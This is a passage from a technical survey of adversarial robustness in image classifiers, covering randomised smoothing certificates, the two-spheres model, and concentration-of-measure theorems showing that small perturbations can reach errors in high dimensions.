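All of this concerns the hardest possible networks, and the ones that people train may be easier. But exact methods have also been limited in practice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that they could then handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only if the networks had been trained to be easy to verify, which somewhat limited what they could learn. Conservative methods can handle larger networks because they give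 up completeness. They either prove that an image is robust or return no answer, sometimes for images that are robust. One such approach designs the network so that its Lipschitz constant is small and known in advance, then derives a safe radius from the gap between the two highest scores. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to billion-parameter models.

### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

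Random noise becomes more informative when it is strong enough to cause some errors. Suppose every coordinate of an image receives independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, but its component in any one direction has standard deviation σ whatever the value of d. If a flat boundary lies at distance r, the share of noisy copies that cross it is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Solving for r gives

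r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1. The model's nearest error is 0.23 from the original input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, which is closer than the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. In high dimensions, a model that errs only occasionally under heavy noise can therefore have an error so close to the original that the difference is invisible.

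Neural networks behave similarly. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the results for most images were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. For one ImageNet photograph, noise at σ = 0.08 produced the wrong label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error with that label at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack was allowed to produce any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so an error with a different label can be much closer than the noise rate for one label suggests.

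They also used an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a minimum for how much a set grows when one adds every point within a given distance of it. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. Its Gaussian version implies that if a model errs on a share μ of an image's noisy copies (with μ below one half), then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary attains this limit exactly, and five trained networks came close to it. The theorem does not prove that the clean image has an error nearby, because it concerns only the noisy copies, which lie about σ√d from the clean image.

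If the link holds, a defence that really moves errors further away should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested six published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have revealed their weakness earlier. The test can also make a working defence look ineffective. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but was no more accurate in noise.

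The link suggests that training on noisy images could be a defence, but the evidence is mixed. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain in robustness, whereas Sutton and colleagues found little gain and a large loss of accuracy. Errors in noise are also hard to eliminate. One CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

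### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues used noise to build a classifier with a robustness guarantee. Their method, randomised smoothing, starts from any existing model, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, which they call the smoothed classifier, rather than to the base classifier.

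1. The base classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The attacker then shifts the image, which shifts the centre of the noise.
2. Of all base classifiers with that vote share, the one that loses the most votes for A after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it.
3. For a shift of l2 size s, this worst-case classifier still gives A a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).
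4. That share stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no smaller perturbation can change the vote.

With more than two labels, if p_A is the share of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up, the certified l2 radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The argument does not depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to classifiers of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier of step 2 changes its answer just beyond R. *Position* (2025) still describes this kind of worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to derive such certificates.

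Nobody can calculate exactly what share of an image's noisy copies a neural network would assign to each class, so Cohen and colleagues estimated these shares from 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label for 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, and 12% at 3. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67% to 44% over the same range, because certifying larger radii requires more noise. Each certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

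The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p could still be slightly below 1, so the certified radius is about 3.8σ. Because the bell curve's tails fall off so quickly, a radius of 8σ would take about 10¹⁶ copies.

Sutton and colleagues criticise these methods because exposing an error with noise may take exponentially many samples. They are right about testing for the base classifier's errors with noise of fixed l2 size. But their criticism does not affect the certificate, which concerns the smoothed classifier and needs the same number of samples whatever the input dimension d.

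### Converting the certificate to l-infinity

An l2 radius of R guarantees safety only against l-infinity perturbations of up to R/√d, so the l-infinity guarantee shrinks as d grows, even though the formula for R does not include d. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the l2 radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, where d = 3,072, the l-infinity guarantee is 0.021, or about 5/255. For a 224 by 224 photograph, where d = 150,528, it is 0.003, or 0.8/255, which is less than one grey level.

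Gaussian noise might simply be the wrong choice for l-infinity perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise would suit other measures of size. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that there is little to gain if the noise in each coordinate is independent and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their proof considers a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise changes the sum by about σ√d, while a perturbation that raises every coordinate by ε changes it by εd. A certificate that relies on vote shares alone has to be valid for this classifier too, so ε can be no more than a constant times σ/√d. In full, the l-infinity radius is at most

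(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

The table applies this limit to the same example.

| Image | d | Radius per coordinate with Gaussian noise | Limit for any such noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 10.6/255 | 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 5.4/255 | 16/255 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 2.3/255 |

Noise that is uniform between −b and b is worse, with a radius below 2b/d however one-sided the vote.

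Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, removed the requirement that the coordinates be independent. They proved that for any noise distribution, a fixed l-infinity guarantee for every base classifier requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the coordinates. They concluded that dividing the Gaussian l2 radius by √d is almost optimal. That is true of the growth with d, but their constants do not rule out a certificate that needs less noise than the Gaussian one. Suppose we want to certify 8/255 on a 224 by 224 photograph whenever the winning label leads by half the votes. On a scale where the range from black to white is 1, their theorem requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.61 per coordinate, while the Gaussian certificate needs about 18.

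### Whether larger images can take more noise

Cohen and colleagues had already argued that a larger image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 pixels for every one in a 32 by 32 version, and averaging each block of 49 divides the noise's standard deviation, σ, by 7. If σ can rise sevenfold on the larger image, in proportion to √d, the l-infinity radius stays the same.

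Averaging blocks of pixels helps only to the extent that the coarser image still contains enough information to classify it. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a certificate of 8/255 at 224 by 224 pixels needs noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Averaging the image down to 32 by 32 would reduce the noise to about 0.46. Ford and colleagues' network reached only 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at a third of that level, so near-unanimous votes would be rare. Under l-infinity perturbations, higher resolution therefore does not have to shrink the certificate, but it does not make a larger one easy to obtain either.

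Some later papers argue that the certified radius also shrinks with the input dimension d for l2 perturbations. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2021) under which the l2 radius is less than 5/√d times a length that most noise vectors do not exceed. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, that length is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ at every d. The limit therefore shrinks only if the total length of the noise is held fixed as d grows.

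Another response is to remove dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary, the same directions in which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilted. Perturbations along those directions then have no effect, which enlarges the certified region. However, the projection may not remove the worst l-infinity perturbation. For example, any projection that preserves overall brightness fully preserves an increase of ε in every pixel.

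### Recent work on cost and validity

Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* reports that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, and argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high where security is critical. Its own guarantees involve no sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) keeps smoothing, because it works with any model, and looks for proxy certificates that take less computation.

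An apparently harmless change to the voting can also make a certificate false. Some systems discard noisy copies that look unrealistic or on which the model is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine copies out of ten and gives one label nine-tenths of the remaining votes. The formula for R then uses a share of 0.9, but only 0.09 of all the noisy copies were kept and given that label. If σ = 0.5 and the other kept copies, 0.01 of the total, all go to a single rival label, the formula gives a radius of 0.64 with the filtered shares and 0.25 with the shares of all copies.

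Only the smaller radius is valid in general, because the fraction of copies that survive the filter can change when the attacker alters the image. Khilji and colleagues proved that filtered shares guarantee no radius unless one knows more about the filter. They also found verified label changes inside the supposedly safe radii of AuditVotes, a released system that filters by confidence. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid without extra runs of the model. The larger radius is valid if the filter keeps a convex region of input space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

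## The two-spheres model: rare errors close to almost every point

The noise experiments linked a model's error rate on noisy copies of an image to the distance between that image and the nearest error. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar link between ordinary test error and adversarial perturbations. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so they invented a task simple enough for a proof. Its inputs lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Half of the points come from each sphere, spread evenly over its surface. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

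### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

A sphere in d dimensions is the set of all points at a fixed distance from a centre, so the surface of a globe is the case d = 3. If we choose any direction as north on a sphere of radius 1, a point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d over the sphere, so a typical height is about 1/√d. Heights on a globe are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but for large d they closely follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d.

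In 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.045, and about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator. The choice of north was arbitrary, so nearly all of the surface lies near any equator, a property called concentration of measure on the sphere.

A cap is the part of a sphere north of some latitude. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the area extends down to 78.5° north. In 500 dimensions, it extends down to about 6° north, and in 150,528 dimensions to about a third of a degree. In such high dimensions, most of the sphere is a short distance from the cap's edge, even though the cap's area is small.

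### Why a single cap is the best case for a defender

The sphere's isoperimetric inequality applies to a model's errors whatever shape they form, not only to a cap. *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (Barnes, Özgür and Wu, 2018) states that if a set of points on the sphere has the same area as a cap, then for any distance t, the points within t of the set cover at least as much area as the points within t of the cap.

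A defender who cannot eliminate a model's errors would want them all in one cap, because that leaves the fewest inputs near an error. Suppose the errors cover 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions. If they form one cap, the average point is 0.10 from the nearest error. If they form two caps at opposite poles, each with half the area, each cap ends slightly further from the equator, but every point now has a cap in its own hemisphere, so the average distance falls to 0.08.

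Together, the two facts imply that almost every point on the sphere is close to an error, even when errors are rare. If errors cover 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions, at least about 98% of the surface lies within 0.2 of an error, however the errors are arranged. The argument does not depend on the classifier's design or training.

### Errors that 20 million samples missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units at d = 500, drawing fresh points at every step, 50 million in all. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. With 95% confidence, its error rate is therefore below about 3 in 10 million on each sphere.

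They then searched for errors with a version of projected gradient descent that keeps each point on its own sphere by rescaling it to its original distance from the centre after every step. The true label therefore cannot change, and the altered point is exactly as likely to appear in the data as the original. Starting from random points, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 would almost certainly be more than 1.2 apart. An ordinary test point is therefore far closer to an error than to any other test point.

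Pictures of the boundary were equally misleading. In a slice through two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres, but in a slice through two of the worst errors, the network assigned the entire outer circle to the inner sphere. Both slices are accurate, but random sampling almost never finds directions like those in the second, because they make up so little of the space.

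The errors appeared only in high dimensions. The same network, trained on 100 points at d = 2, made no visible mistakes on either circle. Gilmer and colleagues could train it so that the attack found no errors, but only up to around 60 dimensions. Their theorem limits how far away errors can be if they exist, but it does not predict whether a trained network has any, so it does not explain this threshold.

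### A network with an ellipsoid for a boundary

The boundary of a ReLU network is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied one that squares its hidden units' signals instead. This quadratic network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number and adds a constant. After a suitable rotation of the input, which gives it new coordinates z₁ to z_d, the decision boundary is

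α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1,

where the network's weights determine the coefficients α. This is an ellipsoid, and it reaches a distance of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. If αᵢ is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere and the network makes errors there. If αᵢ is below 1/1.3², or 0.592, the ellipsoid sticks out through the outer sphere. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.592 and 1, so one can check its robustness without running an attack.

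With 1,000 hidden units at d = 500, the network reached a perfect solution when trained on the same stream of 50 million points, but not when trained on a fixed set of one million. The network trained on the fixed set made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, even though most of its coefficients were outside the correct range.

The reported number of wrong coefficients differs between versions of the paper. One version gives 394 out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. A revision gives 325 and 10⁻²⁰ in its main text but keeps the older numbers elsewhere. The two pairs of numbers may describe different networks, because a caption accompanying the older pair gives 100,000 training points instead of a million. In both cases, most coefficients are wrong and errors are far too rare to find by sampling.

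A network can be this accurate with so many wrong coefficients because its mistakes cancel. To pick a random point on the inner sphere, draw d independent numbers uᵢ from a standard bell curve and divide them all by the length of the resulting vector. The network misclassifies the point if

(α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (α_d − 1)u_d² > 0.

This sum has mean Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². With many coordinates it roughly follows a bell curve, so the error rate is about Φ(mean/standard deviation). If the 500 coefficients are scattered around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about half of them are out of range, but the sum has mean −100 and standard deviation 11.4, so the error rate is only around 10⁻¹⁸. The errors are this rare because terms with coefficients below 1 cancel those with coefficients above 1. An attacker can overcome this by shifting the point towards the axes whose coefficients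 exceed 1.

Gilmer and colleagues caution that the bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate this far out in the tail, although it matched the measured error rate wherever errors were common enough to count. The exact exponents are therefore uncertain, but errors certainly exist, because each of the wrong coefficients guarantees them.

A network can have a very low error rate even if it ignores much of its input. At d = 2,000, the output of a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, half as many as a perfect solution requires. The network's estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Eliminating every error can therefore require a much larger network than reaching a tiny error rate.

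Further training can also undo a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with every coefficient in range and trained it on a fixed set of points. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but within about 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even while its answers on extremely rare ones get worse.

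### The bound on distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the link between error rate and distance holds for every classifier on this data. Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, so its errors cover a fraction 1 − p of the surface.

1. By the isoperimetric inequality, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap.
2. A random point's height is about Z/√d, where Z follows a standard bell curve. A cap with a share 1 − p of the area therefore begins at height a/√d, where a = Φ⁻¹(p).
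3. Near the equator, distance along the surface is almost the same as difference in height. A point outside the cap is therefore about (a − Z)/√d away from it.
4. Z averages zero, and when errors are rare hardly any points lie inside the cap, so the mean distance is about a/√d.

The result is

mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

| d | Greatest mean distance with 1% error | Greatest mean distance with one error in a million |
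|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error. To apply the last row to images, suppose that 224 by 224 photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, with a root-mean-square brightness of half the maximum. For a model with 1% error, the nearest error to a photograph would then be, on average, within about 0.8 grey levels per coordinate.

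The formula resembles the one for Gaussian noise, r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with σ = 1/√d. Adding Gaussian noise of that strength to the origin gives a point almost exactly on the sphere of radius 1, so a random point on the sphere is much like a noisy copy of the origin.

Steps 2 to 4 use approximations that improve as d grows, but Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, proved a theorem that gives a bound without them. The distance from a point to the nearest error cannot change faster than the point moves. Under their theorem, any such function falls t or more below its mean on at most exp(−dt²/2) of the sphere. At an error the distance is zero, which is below the mean by the full mean distance D, so errors cover at most exp(−dD²/2) of the surface. Solving for D gives

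D ≤ √(2 ln(1/(1 − p))/d).

For 1% error at d = 500 this is 0.14, slightly looser than 0.10 but valid without any approximation.

### How close trained networks come to the bound

The theorem gives the best possible distance to an error, so a real network's errors could be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues tested this at d = 500 with the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network, and an eight-layer ReLU network with over 29 million parameters. They trained each network on amounts of data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured it at several stages of training. They estimated error rates using 100,000 random points, and distances to the nearest error by running attacks from 100 points. All three networks stayed close to the bound. A few measurements were slightly above it, as expected when an attack sometimes misses the nearest error.

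At those stages, then, the networks were about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate could be. The networks' errors were enough to explain their adversarial examples, so the remaining question was why they still made any errors.

This comparison covers only networks with enough errors to count. The network that passed the test of 20 million points falls somewhat short of the bound. If all its errors on the inner sphere lay in one cap at a mean distance of 0.18, the cap would cover about 1 point in 36,000, and the test would have found hundreds of errors. An error rate below 3 in 10 million allows a mean distance of at least 0.22. The location of this network's errors therefore contributes to its vulnerability, along with their number.

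A later experiment shows that errors can gather close to the training points. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, a 2019 paper on why networks perform well on new data, uses spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, with d equal to 1,000. A ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer learnt the task from training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. The experimenters then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and the network misclassified all of them.

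As a group, the moved points have the same distribution as fresh test data, which the network usually classifies correctly. The network's decision boundary bends around each training point just far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere, and in 1,000 dimensions these bulges cover almost none of that sphere's surface. Each move changes the true label but not the network's answer, so only the error-set definition counts the moved points as adversarial examples.

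### What the spheres show about images

The two-spheres model shows that a classifier can be highly accurate on random test points and still have errors near almost every point. Some of these errors lie on the spheres, so they are inputs the data distribution could produce. Several defences of the time assumed instead that adversarial examples lie off the surface that holds the data. However, the nearest errors in the space between the spheres were about half as far away as the nearest errors on the spheres.

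The theorem does not make adversarial examples unavoidable, even on the spheres, because its bound applies only when errors have positive area. An optimal classifier has no such errors, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the result as covering one. The quadratic network learnt a perfect solution from enough data. Theorems that cover perfect classifiers use a different definition of an adversarial example and need other assumptions.

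The task itself does not require 50 million examples either. A rule based only on distance from the centre could set a good threshold from one point on each sphere. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, found a method less tailored to this task. They link nearby data points and give each point a value that varies as little as possible across the links. This gives a provably robust way to separate the spheres. The method can rely on distances between points because, in high dimensions, two inner points are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. A small perturbation barely changes a point's typical distance to the rest of the data.

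Whether the bound applies to photographs depends on how they are distributed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, judges that this geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Each sphere in the model has intrinsic dimension d − 1, so its points vary in almost every direction. If the data instead covered a 43-dimensional sphere (the top of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet) inside a space of 150,528 dimensions, the bound for errors on the data surface would depend on 43. With 1% error, it would be about 0.35 instead of 0.006, which is no longer a small perturbation.

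Gilmer and colleagues themselves showed that the bound fails for handwritten digits. They found the direction in which MNIST images vary most and defined a region containing the 1% of training images furthest along it. The region also contained 1% of the test images, but the average test image was at an l2 distance of 6.59 from it. A typical MNIST image has an l2 norm of about 9, and on a sphere of that radius in 784 dimensions, the mean distance to a region this size could be at most about 0.8.

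No trained network is known to make its errors in such a region, but the region's existence rules out any theorem that a model with 1% error on MNIST must have errors closer than 6.59 on average. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had a mean distance of 1.3, while a published robust network with 1.4% error reached an estimated 5.0. So on MNIST, unlike on the spheres, errors can be much further away than ordinary training leaves them, without being fewer.

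## Theorems that say adversarial examples are unavoidable

The two-spheres bound covers one artificial task. Other theorists have proved similar bounds for much broader kinds of data that also hold for any classifier. All the proofs use some form of concentration of measure. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the data and in whether they also cover classifiers that make no errors.

### Classes spread through a cube

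Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked in the unit cube of all possible images. Each class has its own probability density there. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, and a class confined to part of the cube has a higher density somewhere. Let U be the highest density of the class in question, and suppose the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube. For a random member of the class, the classifier is then either wrong already or goes wrong under some perturbation of l2 size at most ε, with probability at least

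1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

"Wrong" means any answer other than the original image's class, as in the corrupted-instance definition. The published formula has exp(−2πε²) because the proof drops a factor of ½ near its end. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected exponent.

1. Draw d independent numbers from a standard bell curve and replace each number z with Φ(z). The result is a random point spread evenly over the cube.
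2. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two Gaussian points that are √(2π) · ε apart therefore land at most ε apart in the cube.
3. The inputs that the classifier does not assign to the class fill at least half of the cube, so they correspond to a set with at least half of the Gaussian probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the points within √(2π) · ε of such a set hold at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the probability.
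4. The safe inputs therefore fill at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube, which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). At most U times that share of the class can lie there.

The table gives the guaranteed probability for a mean squared change of 0.0001, or about 2.6 grey levels per coordinate.

| Input size | d | l2 limit | U = 1 | U = 2 | U = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.11 | no guarantee |
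| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.78 | no guarantee |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 3.88 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

In the simplest case, U = 1, the class fills the whole cube, so a classifier that assigns it only half of the cube misclassifies half of its members before any attack. If two classes split the cube evenly, U = 2 and a perfect classifier can exist. For that classifier, all of the 0.78 at d = 3,072 comes from perturbations.

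If ten classes split the cube evenly, U = 10 and the formula guarantees nothing at d = 3,072. Its bound is loose here because it allows for a class region as large as half the cube. If the classifier assigns only a tenth of the cube to the class, a sharper version in the same paper guarantees a probability of at least 0.96.

At a fixed mean squared change, the exponential term shrinks exponentially with d, so the guarantee approaches certainty unless U grows exponentially too. Whether U grows that fast for photographs depends on the data and can't be determined from geometry.

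Shafahi and colleagues also analysed attacks that change only a few coordinates, each by any amount. With U = 2, altering 136 of 3,072 coordinates, or 950 of 150,528 (0.6%), is enough to get at least 99% of the class misclassified. Both theorems assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube. They would not apply to a classifier that answered "don't know" almost everywhere, although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region.

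### Why the cube theorem is weak for l-infinity perturbations

A perturbation of l2 size ε changes no coordinate by more than ε, so the formula remains true if ε is an l-infinity limit. But an l-infinity limit must be well below 1 to be meaningful, and increasing d no longer strengthens the result. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even with U = 1. The sharper version shows only that at least 53% of the cube consists of inputs that are outside the class region or that an attacker can push out of it, and 50% may have been outside before any perturbation.

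No proof could give a much stronger result, because some classifiers are this robust. Suppose a classifier uses only one pixel and answers "light" if its value exceeds 0.5. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 8/255 can move that pixel by only 8/255. That is enough to change the answer for 6.3% of the "light" images, or 3.1% of the cube, at any d. Under an l2 limit of 0.55, the attacker could change that pixel alone by 0.55 and so change every answer.

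A classifier that averages all the pixels is far more fragile than the one-pixel rule. At d = 3,072, the average of a uniformly random image has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so shifting every pixel by 8/255 moves the average by six standard deviations and can change nearly every answer. High dimension therefore makes some classifiers vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, but a theorem about every classifier must also hold for the one-pixel rule.

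### Any space with concentration of measure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that concentration of measure is enough to make adversarial examples unavoidable in any space. Their concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie further than b from a set holding at least half of it. If concentration is strong, α(b) is tiny even for small b. The paper uses the error-set definition, so the classifier must have a nonzero error rate, q.

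1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is less than q. Suppose, for contradiction, that at most half of the probability lies within b₁ of an error.
2. The remaining points then hold at least half of the probability, so all but a share α(b₁) of it lies within b₁ of them. The errors hold more than that share, so some error must lie within b₁ of a remaining point. This is a contradiction, so more than half of the probability lies within b₁ of an error.
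3. Since that region holds more than half of the probability, going a further distance b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂).

For inputs spread evenly over a cube, α(b) is at most exp(−πb²) for every d. So if a classifier errs on 1% of the cube, an l2 perturbation of 2.42 is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. That is a root-mean-square change of 11 grey levels at d = 3,072 and 1.6 at d = 150,528. The isoperimetric argument behind the cube theorem lowers the 2.42 to 1.86, so the more general method, which uses α, gives a somewhat looser bound.

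Mathematicians call a sequence of spaces a normal Lévy family if α falls at least this fast. Precisely, with distances scaled so that each space has a diameter of about 1, α(b) must be at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²d) for constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on d. To leave at most a share s of inputs safe, an attacker then needs a perturbation of about

(√ln(k₁/q) + √ln(k₁/s)) / √(k₂d).

The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, but its proof gives the sum of two.

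Spheres, balls, cubes and Gaussian distributions all form normal Lévy families. So do rotations, permutations and any data with independent coordinates, if distance counts how many coordinates change. For example, if a classifier has 1% error on inputs with 10,000 independent features, changing 304 features is enough to get from 99% of inputs to one the classifier gets wrong. This example does not apply to images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

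A very low error rate protects most points from small perturbations only if it falls exponentially with d. For at least half of the points in an evenly filled cube to be further than a root-mean-square change of 8/255 from any error, the error rate can be at most about 1 in 13,000 at d = 3,072, and at most 10⁻²⁰² at d = 150,528.

These theorems prove that a perturbation exists, not that anyone can find it. But for data with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks, as long as the error rate is at least one over some polynomial in the input dimension d.

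### Images from a smooth generator

Evenly filled cubes and independent pixels look nothing like photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, started from a more realistic source of images, a generative model that turns m random numbers into a picture. These latent variables follow independent bell curves. The generator is smooth: if the latent point moves a distance t, the image moves at most Lt, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label some perturbation of size η or less can change is at least

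1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent variables. For each label, the latent points that lead to other labels have a total probability of at least one half, so most latent points lie close to one of them. The generator turns a short move between latent points into a small change in the image, and the changed image is also one that the generator can produce.

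At η = 2L, the guaranteed share is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √m, and L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of the length of a typical image when m = 100 and 2% when m = 10,000. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, d, so a high-resolution image from a generator with few latent variables can be robust.

More labels make the bound tighter. The median image needs a perturbation of at most 0.67L with two equally common labels, 0.36L with ten, and 0.20L with a thousand. A classifier attains the two-label limit if its boundary is flat in the latent space and the generator stretches distances by exactly L.

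Perturbations that leave the set of generated images can be smaller than those that stay within it, but Fawzi and colleagues showed how to limit the difference to a factor of two. Their method replaces any input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the replacement is within r of the result, because the original is a generated image at that distance. The replacement is therefore at most 2r from the original, so changing the answer takes at least half the distance that an attack within the generated images would need.

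They also proved that one perturbation can fool two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, the guarantee for changing both answers with the same perturbation is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for a single classifier. This may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

The smoothness assumption rules out gaps between classes, because a generator with a finite Lipschitz constant can morph any of its images into any other through a continuous series of images. A separate generator for each class would allow gaps, and the bound would no longer hold in this form. The theorem also applies to the human visual system, because it too assigns labels to images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high latent dimension can describe natural images.

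In 2018 they compared the bound with trained networks, using a generator with 100 latent variables. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that a perturbation of 10% of the image's length must be enough to change the classification of at least a quarter of images. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Even when the attack had to stay within the generated images, the figure for the adversarially trained network was only 0.83%. The theorem therefore did not rule out networks at least ten times as robust, and could not explain why such small perturbations were enough.

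### A bound from the cost of moving probability

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the shape of the data with a condition on how much it costs to rearrange. Picture a probability distribution as a pile of sand. The transport distance W between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that the sand must travel, under the best plan, to turn one pile into the other. The condition, Talagrand's transport inequality, is that for every other distribution ν, the distance from the class's distribution μ satisfies

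W(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 · KL(ν‖μ)),

where KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The constant σ plays the part of the natural noise level in the class. If the classifier errs on a share q of the class, the bound follows in four steps.

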